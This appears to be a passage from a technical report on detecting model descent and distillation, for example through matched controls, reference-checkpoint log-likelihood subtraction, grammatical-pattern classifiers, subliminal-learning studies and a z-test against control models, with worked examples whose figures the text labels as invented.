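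Late in training, the larger models grew more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun. If this trend with size continues beyond 410 million weights, small twins will give too low a baseline for the models in current disputes. The trend may be stronger than measured, because Fehlauer and colleagues included seed 3 of the largest model, which van der Wal and colleagues had identified as one of two runs with abnormal training.

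### Building a shared-data distribution

The Pythia twins represent nearly complete overlap between two corpora. Rival companies presumably share less, and an investigator would want to know how the score changes with the amount shared. One could measure this directly:

1. Cut a public corpus into 20 equal parts at random, after removing duplicates so that no document appears in two parts.
2. Train one model on ten of the parts. Train partners on ten parts each, of which 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 are the same as the first model's.
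3. Give every run a new seed for its starting weights and its data order, and keep the architecture, tokenizer and training length fixed.
4. Repeat with several seeds at each level, score every pair on the same unseen prompts, and plot the average and spread against the overlap.

Suppose average agreement rises from 0.70 with no shared parts to 0.78 with all ten shared, with little spread (these numbers are invented). Shared data could then explain a suspect pair's score of 0.76 only if about 75% of the two models' training data overlapped. A court could ask the developers to support that claim about their training sets. A pair at 0.88 would score higher than any amount of overlap produced with this training recipe.

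Random parts of one corpus contain different documents from the same websites, on the same subjects and in the same proportions. Models trained on them should already be quite alike, so the left end of the curve isn't the independent null. A second curve could use corpora from different sources. The investigator should also repeat the exercise with partners of another architecture or size, because the accused developer is unlikely to have used the accuser's recipe.

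Using existing models could save part of this work. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes 18 small models trained on one public corpus with one tokenizer, six seeds for each of three architectures (Pythia, Mamba and RWKV). These models form 45 pairs with the same architecture and 108 with different ones, so an investigator could measure how much agreement depends on architecture when the data are fixed. Van der Wal and colleagues list other collections with many seeds, including ten runs of the older GPT-2 design and 25 runs of BERT, a model that fills in missing words. Most of these collections cover only the right end of the curve, where the corpora are the same.

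An investigator who uses released models should check that their labels are correct. Van der Wal and colleagues published three models that were meant to differ from the original only in their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) discovered in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that these starting weights hadn't been generated from different seeds, and trained two replacement models. Anyone who had compared the published versions would have wrongly concluded that starting weights make no difference.

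One pair of Pythia twins also appears to be mislabeled. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) leaves out the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights because its saved versions might not match the published data order. Kuditipudi and colleagues later tested pythia-2.8b-deduped for traces of training order and found the order of the full Pile (p-value about $10^{-60}$), with no sign of the deduplicated order. The two 2.8-billion-weight models therefore probably trained on the same corpus in the same order, so using them as a pair would set the baseline too high.

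### Public collections of a teacher's answers

Some public training data includes another model's answers. ShareGPT contains conversations that ChatGPT users posted online. UltraChat consists of dialogues generated with ChatGPT, and Alpaca consists of 52,000 examples generated with an earlier OpenAI model. HC3 contains human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Several of the fine-tuned Pythia models that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested are named after one of these datasets, such as pythia-ultrachat and pythia-6.9b-HC3. Their developers could download the data without sending a prompt to OpenAI.

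Training on such a collection is distillation, whoever collected the answers, so it counts as descent. But it doesn't show that the student's developer queried the teacher, opened fraudulent accounts or broke any terms of service. The claim that B learned from A may be true even if the accusation that matters legally, that B's developer extracted A's answers, is false.

Removing a teacher model's name from a dataset may not remove the teacher's influence. Tang and colleagues studied subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. They trained small teachers to favour a particular animal, had them write sequences of numbers, filtered the sequences, and fine-tuned students on what remained. For each comparison, they also trained control students with the same settings on numbers from the original model, which lacked the preference.

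When the student and teacher came from the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did. When the models differed in both starting weights and data order, 19% did, and the typical increase among those was under one percentage point. Exceeding every one of many controls is a strict standard, and far fewer than 19% would have met it by chance. Random numbers drawn with the teacher's frequencies, in an order unrelated to the prompt, kept 40% to 92% of the effect within the same Pythia model, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, another model family. These are small models with a deliberately implanted preference, and the strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student's general language ability suffered. They are therefore a weak basis for predicting how much of ChatGPT's style a large model takes from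 ShareGPT.

The same approach can help separate public collections from private queries. An investigator would fine-tune one control from the suspect's starting checkpoint on the public collections available at the time. A second control, the placebo, would train on the same prompts with answers from an unrelated model. Tang and colleagues used a similar placebo in other experiments, a teacher trained in the same way on documents that mention no animals. Suppose the suspect's similarity to the alleged teacher is 0.74, the first control's is 0.71 and the placebo's is 0.60. The public answers account for 0.11 of the suspect's 0.14 excess over the placebo. Only the remaining 0.03 could be evidence of private queries, and a different mix of public data might explain that too.

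Since outsiders rarely know which collections a developer used, the first control should include every collection it could plausibly have used. That favours the accused developer, which seems right when the accusation is so serious. A collection from 2023 can't contain habits that the teacher acquired in 2025, so an investigator can also look for recent habits that are missing from every public collection recent enough to include them.

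### Controlling for each item separately

Tests for contamination, meaning that a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, have a related problem. A common test gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. A match may come from memory, but it may also occur because the ending was easy to guess. Similarly, two unrelated models may agree because the prompt allows few plausible answers.

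Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, examined this test on seven open models and 500 mathematics problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. Anand gave the models the first 60% of each problem and flagged a completion if it scored at least 0.75 on ROUGE-L, a measure from 0 to 1 of how many words two texts share in the same order. This produced 384 flags. Short endings were much easier to match. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was flagged on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left, and on 5.5% of those with at least 25.

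Testing a model on problems it can't have seen measures false positives directly. Anand used 60 problems from the AIME, an American competition, half from 2025 and half from 2026. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, but three of the models may have seen the 2025 ones.

| Share of the problem given | Flagged by ROUGE-L, both years | Flagged by exact match, both years | Flagged by exact match, 2026 only |
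|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 80% | 13.1% | 8.6% | 6.2% |

When models were given the first 60% of each problem, the ROUGE-L rate for individual models ranged from zero to 6.7% (four of 60 problems). When they are given the first 80%, even a word-for-word match is poor evidence of memorization, because many AIME problems end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which is all the model has left to write.

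Anand then tried two controls on the 384 flags. The first, a length-matched permutation null, compares each completion with the endings of other problems of similar length. If a completion matches its own ending no better than it matches the closest 1% of those, stock phrasing can explain the flag. Anand had predicted that this control would remove at least 30% of the flags, but it removed only 21%. Most of the endings were predictable from their own problem, for example because the last words repeat a quantity defined earlier, and a comparison with the endings of other problems can't detect that.

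The second control gives the same problem to models from other families. Anand kept a flag only if those models' median score was below 0.5. This removed most flags for six of the seven models and about half for the seventh, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. About 116 of the 384 flags remained, about 86 of them from the two Qwen2.5-Instruct models. The larger still had flags on 11.4% of the problems and the smaller on 5.8%, compared with at most 1.6% for any other model. The Qwen2.5 signal also persisted when Anand gave the models 40% or 80% of each problem.

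A test for descent could use the same control. The investigator would count a match between A and B only on prompts where most other models answered differently, rather than subtracting one average level of agreement. This removes matches caused by easy answers or widely shared public data, and the investigator doesn't need to know which of the two caused a given match. It can't remove matches caused by data that only A and B share, such as a public collection that other developers ignored, so the investigator would still need to explain any matches that remain.

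The control also removes real evidence if the comparison models share it. If most families had memorised a problem, each family's high score would look normal beside the others, so none would be flagged. Similarly, a test for descent from A would lose evidence of descent if most of the controls had also learned from A.

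## How can the effect of a shared base model be separated from the effect of a teacher?

If the suspect and the alleged teacher share a base model, an investigator can account for it by fine-tuning copies of that base on different sets of answers, since the copies then differ only in those answers. Controls from other model families can't account for the shared base. An earlier checkpoint of the suspect can also serve as a control, and it needs no new training.

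### Why two fine-tunes of one base look alike

Suppose one developer fine-tunes the base model P into A, and another fine-tunes it into B. The log-probability that A gives to a token is P's log-probability plus a change $d_A$ from A's fine-tuning. For B the change is $d_B$. The difference between the two models is then

$$\log p_A - \log p_B = (\log p_P + d_A) - (\log p_P + d_B) = d_A - d_B$$

The shared base model P cancels when A and B are compared, so they differ only where fine-tuning affected them differently. Where fine-tuning changed both models only slightly, they give nearly the same probabilities, even though neither learned from the other.

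Fine-tuning can use very little data compared with pretraining. In the experiments by Rawat and colleagues, each student trained three times on about 1,000 answers of at most 2,048 tokens each, or about 6 million tokens at most. Even the small Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens, about 50,000 times as many.

Fine-tuning may also bring out habits that the base already had. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that base models prompted to act as assistants mostly use a few stock metaphors, such as the river and the thief, much as fine-tuned models do. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the metaphor that dominated in the base model did not always dominate after fine-tuning. The paper suggests that a base model holds several such associations and that fine-tuning may determine which one appears. If so, two developers who fine-tune the same base with similar aims could easily bring out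 the same one.

*TokenPrint* (2026) compares the tokens that models rank as most probable. It found that, in every lineage with several members, models were more similar to each other than to models from other lineages. A random pair from the same lineage scored higher for similarity than a random pair from different lineages about 86% of the time. These lineages can include parents and their derivatives as well as siblings. *ConSCompF* (2025) found that two siblings, Mistral and OpenHermes 2.5, produce similar outputs, which the paper attributes to their shared base.

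### Four versions of one base model

Suppose A is a fine-tune of base model P, and an investigator knows that suspect B also started from P. To find out whether B learned from A, the investigator keeps one copy of P unchanged and fine-tunes three others on the same prompts with the same settings. One trains on human answers, one on another teacher's, and one on A's. The investigator then measures how similar each copy is to A on prompts that none of them trained on. The scores below are invented.

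| Version of P | Similarity to A | Increase over the row above | What the increase isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.64 | | |
| Trained on human answers | 0.66 | 0.02 | learning to answer prompts of this kind |
| Trained on another teacher's answers | 0.70 | 0.04 | learning to write like a chatbot |
| Trained on A's answers | 0.82 | 0.12 | learning from A in particular |

The 0.64 in the first row includes everything P and A already had in common: the base, the public data behind it, and answers that any competent model would give. If B scores 0.70, it is no closer to A than a model that never saw A's answers, so the score is not evidence of distillation. If B scores 0.79, then 0.09 remains unexplained. That difference is three quarters of the effect of training on A's answers, but it doesn't mean three quarters of B's training data came from A, because similarity may not rise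 in proportion to the amount of data.

The last difference, 0.12, matters most for an accusation, and it depends on the choice of the other teacher. A teacher that learned from A would make the difference too small, while one with a very unusual style would make it too large. The investigator should use several other teachers and compare B with the highest-scoring result. Repeating each version with several random seeds would show how much of a difference is due to chance. The answers should also be of similar length in every version, or the score may partly measure answer length.

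Human answers written before 2022 are the safest choice, since paid writers may now use a chatbot. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) built the collection in *Who's Behind the Text?* to train and test methods of identifying which model family wrote a text, but it would also suit this design. Its training set has 29,952 human texts, including news and encyclopedia articles. For each human text, models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama) wrote a text of 90 to 220 words from the same prompt, such as a headline. An investigator could use the collection for all three fine-tuned versions, though the results might not carry over to chat.

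Published experiments cover parts of the design. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on a Llama model's answers and another on a Gemma model's answers to the same prompts. A classifier told the two students apart 98.9% of the time, compared with 59.8% for the two ChatGPT students built on different bases. The teacher mattered much more to this classifier than the base did. But the 98.9% measures how well the classifier could distinguish the two Qwen students, not how closely each resembles its teacher.

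Ko and colleagues tested that more directly with ATLAS, a method that fits a separate small adaptation of one language model to each model family's writing, then checks which adaptation best predicts a new text. ATLAS identified the teacher of every distilled model they tried, including students of the same teacher built on different bases. Identifying the author of a single text was harder. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 74.3% when both the kind of text and the version of the model were new, so a teacher's style can't be entirely stable across versions.

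A fuller version of the design would cross several bases with several teachers. Shi, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this with image classifiers in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models*. They trained a teacher in each of four network architectures and distilled every teacher into students of all four, for 16 students per distillation method. With such a grid, an investigator can check whether a teacher's mark appears in all of its students or only in those that resembled it before distillation.

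### Subtracting an earlier checkpoint

Training new models is expensive and requires a good guess about how B's developer trained B. The method of Rawat and colleagues uses only models that already exist. It compares the suspect with a reference checkpoint, such as the model its developer started from, to find which candidate teacher's text is more predictable to the suspect than to the checkpoint.

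1. Choose a reference checkpoint R of the suspect S, ideally one that never trained on any candidate's answers.
2. Take a set of public prompts. They need not be the prompts that S's developer used.
3. Collect every candidate teacher's answers to these prompts, and cut them all at the same maximum length.
4. Compute the average log-likelihood per token of each answer under S, and again under R.
5. Subtract the second number from the first, and average over all prompts.
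6. Name the candidate with the highest result.

In symbols, if $y_i^{(k)}$ is candidate $k$'s answer to prompt $x_i$ and $L_M$ is the average log-likelihood per token under model $M$, the candidate's score is

$$s_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L_S\big(y_i^{(k)} \mid x_i\big) - L_R\big(y_i^{(k)} \mid x_i\big)\Big]$$

Take two candidates, X and Y, with these invented values:

| Candidate | Log-likelihood under S | Log-likelihood under R | Score |
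|---|---|---|---|
| X | −0.90 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| Y | −1.30 | −1.60 | 0.30 |

The score points to Y, whereas raw log-likelihood would point to X because X's text is easier for S to predict. X's text was almost as easy for R to predict, before the training in question, so S gives each of X's tokens only about 5% more probability than R does. For Y, the difference of 0.30 means that S gives each token about 35% more probability, since $e^{0.30}$ is about 1.35.

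R corresponds to the untrained version in the four-version design, and the rival candidates correspond to the other teachers. If S only learned to write more like a chatbot in general, all the candidates' scores should rise, and the gap between the top two would stay small. The test needs only text from the candidates, so they can include hosted models such as Claude. It also needs token probabilities from S and R, which many hosted models don't provide.

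### How well the subtraction identifies teachers

Rawat and colleagues tested 19 of 24 students. The 24 covered every combination of four base models, three teachers and two sets of mostly mathematical prompts, OpenMathInstruct-2 and s1. They tested each student with prompts from the set it was not trained on. The candidates were the three teachers and Gemma-3-27B-IT. For each method, the table shows the share of students whose teacher it identified under the better of two decision rules.

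| Method | Llama-3.3-70B taught (7 students) | Qwen3-8B taught (6) | GPT-OSS-120B taught (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Raw log-likelihood | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Log-likelihood adjusted for how far the text compresses | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Overlap of words and phrases | 100% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Similarity of embeddings | 100% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Log-likelihood minus the reference checkpoint's | 100% | 100% | 100% |

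The perfect results for Llama students in the middle rows are weaker evidence than they seem. A method that answered "Llama" for every student would score 100%, 0% and 0%, the same as the adjusted log-likelihood. Llama's answers are also unusually easy to recognise. All 200 sampled answers contained numbered "Step" headings, about seven each on average, which a student can copy.

Subtracting the reference helped the phrase-overlap method much less, raising its accuracy from 33.3% to 66.7% for Qwen students and from 0% to 16.7% for GPT-OSS students. So the good results come from combining the subtraction with log-likelihoods, and an investigator who sees only text can't expect to match them.

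Rawat and colleagues also counted how often the true teacher ranked first on a single prompt. The smallest p-value, about $4 \times 10^{-121}$, is $0.25^{200}$, which is what a student gets if its teacher ranks first on all 200 prompts. The null hypothesis is that the four candidates are ranked at random. Rejecting it shows that the result isn't noise, but a poor choice of reference checkpoint could still push the same wrong candidate to the top on every prompt.

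The method also worked on models that Rawat and colleagues had not trained themselves. From ten candidates, it identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all six models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and of s1.1-32B, which another group trained on R1's answers. These cases are easy in one respect, because the developers name the base model and it is available to download.

Rawat and colleagues saved a Qwen2.5-1.5B student after every 16 training examples. With each of the three teachers they tested, the true teacher ranked first after only 32 examples. They tried this with only one base model. The result suggests that the method is sensitive, but it also limits what a positive result can prove, because a few dozen of A's answers could easily reach B through a public dataset, and B's abilities would hardly depend on them.

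All these tests assume that the true teacher is among the candidates. Deciding whether any candidate taught the student requires a threshold for the gap between the top two candidates, and that decision has its own error rates.

### When the reference or the text is wrong

A good reference model should contain everything in the suspect model except the training being tested. Rawat and colleagues checked this with students built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model that Meta had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They identified every GPT-OSS student correctly when they used that model or the older Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the reference. When they used the plain base version of either model instead, accuracy fell to 0% for GPT-OSS students but stayed at 100% for students of Llama-3.3-70B.

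This probably happened because the subtraction now also captured Meta's instruction tuning. Suppose that this tuning had made X's text in the example above more predictable by 0.50, and Y's by 0.15. Under a reference without the tuning, the log-likelihoods would be −1.45 for X and −1.75 for Y. The scores would then be 0.55 and 0.45, and the method would wrongly name X as the teacher. If X is a Llama model, the same error would also help the method classify real Llama students correctly, so the 100% for them doesn't show that the plain base is a good reference.

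A reference model can also hide the teacher's effect if it was itself distilled from that teacher. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, tested the method on twelve public models descended from two of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models. Other groups had trained these descendants further, in ten cases without any new answers from R1. On mathematical prompts, the method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve when the references were the original Qwen models, but of only three when the references were the already distilled models. Subtracting the distilled references had removed R1's effect along with the base model's. An outsider who doesn't know when the alleged distillation took place could easily make this mistake and wrongly clear the suspect. Some suspects have no suitable reference. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, for example,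 has no obvious earlier checkpoint.

The choice of prompts also matters. Rawat and colleagues found that programming prompts worked almost as well as mathematical ones, even though the students had trained on mathematics. But when Jang and colleagues used ordinary conversation prompts, the method traced none of the twelve descendants to R1 on one set and four on another. Later training can't be the main explanation, because the two distilled parents had none, and the method still missed both on the first set and one on the second. R1's influence may be harder to detect in everyday conversation than in mathematical reasoning.

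The method seems to identify a teacher mostly from its reasoning. R1 writes a long chain of reasoning before each final answer, and when Rawat and colleagues scored only the final answers, the method identified the teacher for none of the real-world students. R1's final answers average fewer than 300 words, compared with several thousand for its full output. Since Rawat and colleagues cut every text at 2,048 tokens, most of what they normally scored for R1 must have been reasoning. This is a serious problem for accusations that involve closed models, which often show only a summary of their reasoning. The method could pick an open candidate whose full reasoning is available over the closed model that was the actual teacher.

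Unusual instructions can also make a teacher harder to identify. Rawat and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B with a template that changes its style, then trained students on its answers. The method identified the teacher for only half of the students. Accuracy rose to three in four when the investigators showed each candidate a few of the student's answers as examples, which brought the candidates' style closer to the student's.

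### Tracing single sentences

The same comparison can work sentence by sentence. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) computes the probability of each sentence in distilled models' answers under the teacher, the student before distillation, and the student after it. It uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long sentences don't automatically score lower.

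If a sentence written by the distilled model has a probability of 0.6 under the teacher and 0.2 under the original student, it probably came from the teacher. The reverse pattern suggests that it came from the student's base model. If all three models give the sentence about the same probability, distillation made no difference to it. Liu and colleagues call the remaining sentences boosted. The teacher and the original student give these similar probabilities, but the distilled model gives a clearly different one, usually higher.

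On difficult science and mathematics questions, sentences from the teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the total on average. Sentences from the teacher were most common near the start of an answer, where the models analyse the question and plan. Boosted sentences are weak evidence of which model was the teacher, because the student could already produce them and another teacher might also have made them more likely. An investigator could therefore give more weight to the openings of answers and to sentences the original student was unlikely to produce. This also requires token probabilities from the alleged teacher, so it works only for open models.

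### Evidence from grammar

If the suspect is available only as a chat service, an investigator can examine only its text. Comparing its words with each candidate's is a poor way to identify the teacher, even when every student has the same base. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) distilled five open models into copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for tasks such as summarising and answering questions. In one example, where the true teacher was Llama3-8B, the student's words on news summaries were clearly closest to the teacher's, with a similarity of 0.71 compared with 0.60 for the next candidate. On general instructions, however, the teacher scored 0.26 and another candidate, Mixtral, scored 0.27. Overall, the similarity scores separated true teachers from false ones hardly better than chance.

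Wadhwa and colleagues had more success with parts of speech. They replaced each word with a tag for its part of speech, so that "the old house collapsed" becomes determiner, adjective, noun, verb. They took the 50 most common four-tag patterns in the teachers' texts and trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by its use of them. Then they applied the classifier to the students' texts. A student may learn to build sentences like its teacher even when its topic and wording are different.

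In the paper's table of results, this classifier was right 51% to 71% of the time on seven datasets, compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier based on words and short phrases was right 44% to 68% of the time. The grammatical patterns did better on six of the seven datasets, by 2 to 13 percentage points, while phrases did slightly better on general instructions. (The paper's text gives somewhat different figures but reports the same exception.) So the advantage over phrases is real but often small, and an error rate of 29% or more is far too high to justify an accusation.

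Because all the students were copies of GPT-2, the differences between them must come from the teachers. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how a different base would affect the patterns. Jang and colleagues tried the classifier on the twelve descendants of R1, which are built on Qwen models. The classifier attributed nine of them to R1 on mathematical prompts, but only one on conversation prompts.

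SCOUT also uses grammatical patterns but adds a baseline. It averages each candidate's patterns into a profile and discards the 15% of patterns that vary least between candidates. It then measures how far the suspect's answers are from each profile, subtracts the average distance from that profile to the other candidates' answers to the same prompt, and divides by the spread of those distances. This keeps a candidate from being counted as close to the suspect merely because its style is close to that of every candidate.

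SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher for all twelve descendants and both distilled parents, on both conversation and mathematical prompts. It needs no earlier checkpoint, and it still identified the teacher after further training. But its baseline comes from the candidate teachers and doesn't remove what the suspect inherited from its own base. If the base already wrote like one of the candidates, SCOUT could wrongly attribute the resemblance to distillation. Jang and colleagues therefore also ran it on the two original Qwen models, and it attributed neither to R1. An investigator should make the same check whenever the base is available.

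### When a shared base strengthens a teacher's effect

Subtracting the base model's score assumes that the effects of the base and the teacher are additive, but research on subliminal learning suggests that they may not be. In the original experiment (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a student model acquired a preference for owls from number sequences its teacher had generated. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) notes that this worked mainly when the teacher and student had the same starting weights.

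Blank and colleagues explain this with steering vectors. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector. The vector also slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same weights can imitate those changes by learning a similar vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on students disappeared.

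Another model represents the same preference differently, so the numbers don't lead it to the same vector. Blank and colleagues extracted a vector for each of ten traits from OLMo and from Qwen. Each model's vectors helped it predict number sequences that it had written under the same trait. But OLMo's vectors made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's sequences.

Tang and colleagues found a larger effect when teacher and student shared a starting point. Among students that exceeded every control, the median increase in the probability of the favoured animal was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same Pythia model. It was 6.0 points when they had the same starting weights but had seen the data in different orders, and 0.8 points when both the weights and the data order differed. The contrast was smaller in OLMo, at 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 points for models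 with different starting weights and training data.

The advantage of a shared base model may depend on how the student learns. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, and found no consistent advantage from a shared base. In 13 of 30 pairs of different models, the student learned more from the other model than from a teacher made from its own base. Most accusations involve training on text collected from a hosted model, which is closer to the experiments with number sequences.

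The effect also depends on the system prompt and the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied students fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. One student's answers showed a preference for wolves 50.4% of the time when the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, was the same as in training. Without a system prompt, the share fell to 12.9%, close to the 8.9% baseline. The effect vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did observe it under full training, but in a much smaller model, so the difference may be due to the models or the training settings. Investigators should test for an inherited trait under several system prompts, including the suspect model's default, before concluding that it is absent.

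In the four-version design, the investigator can look for this strengthening by repeating the experiment from a base unrelated to A. Suppose the four versions of an unrelated base Q score 0.44, 0.49, 0.56 and 0.62 (again invented). Training on A's answers instead of another teacher's adds 0.06, compared with 0.12 when the base was P. Half of the effect measured with P therefore depends on the base that A and the student share. Subtracting the untrained version's score doesn't remove this half, but it still counts as evidence of descent because it is an effect of A's answers.

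The example also shows why every control must start from the suspect's own base. The real student built on Q scores 0.62, lower than the 0.64 of the untrained P. An investigator who used Q to work out how a student of A should score would therefore flag P, which learned nothing from A. If B started from P, an investigator using controls built on Q would expect A's answers to add only 0.06. If they then found an excess of 0.12, they might conclude that B's developer had used far more of A's answers than it did.

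A shared base can make some evidence easier to find. If A and B both started from P, the investigator can look in B for odd habits that A has and P lacks. B can't have inherited such a habit from P, and if B trained on A's answers, the shared base makes the habit more likely to carry over. A and B may still have picked up the habit from the same public fine-tuning data, so the investigator should also check whether other fine-tunes of P have it.

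## How does a test against control models work, and when does it fail?

An investigator who can't afford to train matched controls can use models that other people have already released. Nikolić and colleagues built a test that does this. It flags B as derived from A if B agrees with A significantly more often than with any control model.

The test is meant to detect derivation, mainly by fine-tuning, and not distillation. If a developer fine-tunes base model P on A's answers, the resulting model will usually still agree with P more often than with A, so the test wouldn't flag A if P is among the controls. A negative result is therefore no evidence against B having been trained on A's answers.

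### The test step by step

1. Collect incomplete sentences whose next word is hard to guess. Nikolić and colleagues had five chat models write them, with 5 to 20 words each. One example is "Scholars carefully examined the fragile".
2. Draw T of these prompts at random, send them to every model, and record each model's most probable next token. If a hosted model varies its answers, send each prompt several times and take the most common token.
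3. Compute the agreement score $\mu$ between A and B.
4. For each control model $C_i$, compute the same score, $\mu_i$, between $C_i$ and B.
5. For each control, run a z-test of whether $\mu$ is higher than $\mu_i$.
6. Adjust for the number of z-tests, and flag B only if A beats every control.

A z-test divides the difference between two shares by its standard error. In the usual form for two proportions,

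$$z_i = \frac{\mu-\mu_i}{\sqrt{2\,\bar\mu_i(1-\bar\mu_i)/T}}, \qquad \bar\mu_i=\frac{\mu+\mu_i}{2}$$

A z above 1.645 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

Step 6 uses the Holm-Bonferroni method, which limits the chance of even one false success among several tests. The investigator sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The procedure stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Suppose that B agrees with A on 52% of 4,000 prompts, and with three controls on 45%, 50% and 50%.

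| Control's agreement with B | p-value | Highest p-value allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.0000000002 | 0.017 | A is closer |
| 0.50 | 0.037 | 0.025 | not shown, so stop |
| 0.50 | 0.037 | 0.05 | not reached |

The test doesn't flag B, although each p-value is below 0.05. The correction is stricter than it needs to be here. A must beat every control, so the test can falsely identify A as closest only if A beats a control that is really as close. A single test at the 5% level limits the chance of that to 5%. Without the correction, the test would find a few more true derivatives and still stay within that limit.

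If nobody has named a parent, a second version of the test finds the model closest to B among all candidate parents and controls. If that model is a control, the test flags nothing. Otherwise, it compares that candidate with all the other models in the same way. Nikolić and colleagues used this version for their main results.

### What more prompts can show

Suppose B agrees with A on 52% of prompts and with the best control on 50%. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 percentage points, so z is about 0.9 and the p-value is 0.19. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.7 points, so z is about 2.8 and the p-value is 0.002. The models and the two-point difference are the same in both tests, but an investigator would flag B only in the test with 10,000 prompts.

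The p-value describes how the result might change with a different random draw of prompts. A low p-value means that A would probably still be the closest model on new prompts of the same kind. It doesn't show that A's lead is larger than a non-parent model would usually have, because that depends on how much unrelated models differ from one another.

Some model will always be closest to B unless two are exactly tied. With enough prompts, its lead will become statistically significant even if B has no parent among the models compared. In this example, a lead of two points becomes significant at about 3,400 prompts, one point at about 13,500, and half a point at about 54,000. The Pythia twins that Kuditipudi and colleagues compared show how large such a lead can be.

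The plain z-test also treats $\mu$ and $\mu_i$ as if they came from separate sets of prompts. In fact all the models answer the same prompts, and an easy prompt makes both A and the control likely to match B. Suppose that with 1,000 prompts both match B on 400, only A does on 120, and only the control does on 100. The prompts on which both match, or neither does, can't show which is closer. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the other 220:

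$$z=\frac{120-100}{\sqrt{120+100}}\approx 1.35$$

The plain formula gives 0.89 for the same answers, so ignoring the pairing usually makes the test too conservative. A paired test would reach significance at about 1,500 prompts instead of 3,400, but it would also need fewer prompts to flag a model that is closest to B for some reason other than descent.

### Results on two benchmarks

Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on two sets of popular models from the sharing platform Hugging Face. Bench-A has ten pretrained models with 1 to 4 billion weights and ten fine-tuned versions of each. Bench-B has 57 pretrained models, 383 derived from them, and 148 with no known parent in the collection, all with fewer than 1 billion weights. The parentage labels for Bench-A come from the uploaders' statements. Some of Bench-B's labels rest on weaker evidence, such as a model's name or the similarity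 of its weights to another's.

In the table, precision is the share of the test's claims that are correct, and recall is the share of true derivatives for which the test finds the right parent.

| Prompts | Bench-A precision | Bench-A recall | Bench-B precision | Bench-B recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

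With 3,000 prompts, recall was 89% on Bench-A and 82% on Bench-B. Results varied little between five different sets of 1,000 prompts.

Precision falls as the number of prompts rises, although in most statistical work more data makes a positive finding more reliable. With few prompts, only large leads are statistically significant, and these usually belong to true parents. Adding prompts makes small leads significant too, so the test also picks out models that just happen to be similar. An investigator could avoid this by also requiring a minimum lead, but would then have to justify the minimum.

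The rankings show roughly where the decline would end. With 3,000 prompts, the true parent was the closest model for 93% of the derived models in Bench-A and 89% in Bench-B. With unlimited prompts, the test would name a parent for every model, and about 93% of its claims on Bench-A would be correct. On Bench-B, it would name the correct parent for about 341 of the 383 derived models but would also assign a parent to the 148 models that have none, so only about 64% of its claims would be correct.

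Precision isn't the same as one minus the false-positive rate. Every model tested in Bench-A has its parent among the ten candidates, so the benchmark can't show how often the test would name a parent for a model that has none there. In Bench-B, the figures for 2,000 prompts imply about 26 wrong claims. The false-positive rate for the 148 models without a known parent could be anywhere from zero, if every wrong claim named the wrong parent for a true derivative, to about 17%, if every wrong claim concerned one of those 148 models.

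Precision was close to 100% when Nikolić and colleagues named one suspected parent in advance. But they chose the false parents at random, and a random model is rarely the closest. Real accusers are more likely to suspect a model because it already looks similar. If they always pick the closest model that isn't the parent, the advantage of naming a suspect in advance disappears.

In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reran the test on 176 models from 16 families. The test identified 146 of 160 true derivatives and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 pairs that matched a derivative with another family's base model. That false-positive rate is very low, but the 2,400 pairs come from 160 derivatives, each compared with 15 wrong bases. If the true base was among the controls, a wrong base could pass only by being closer to the derivative than the true base was. Removing the true base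 from the controls would make the test harder and more realistic for a suspect model of unknown origin.

### How to choose and send the prompts

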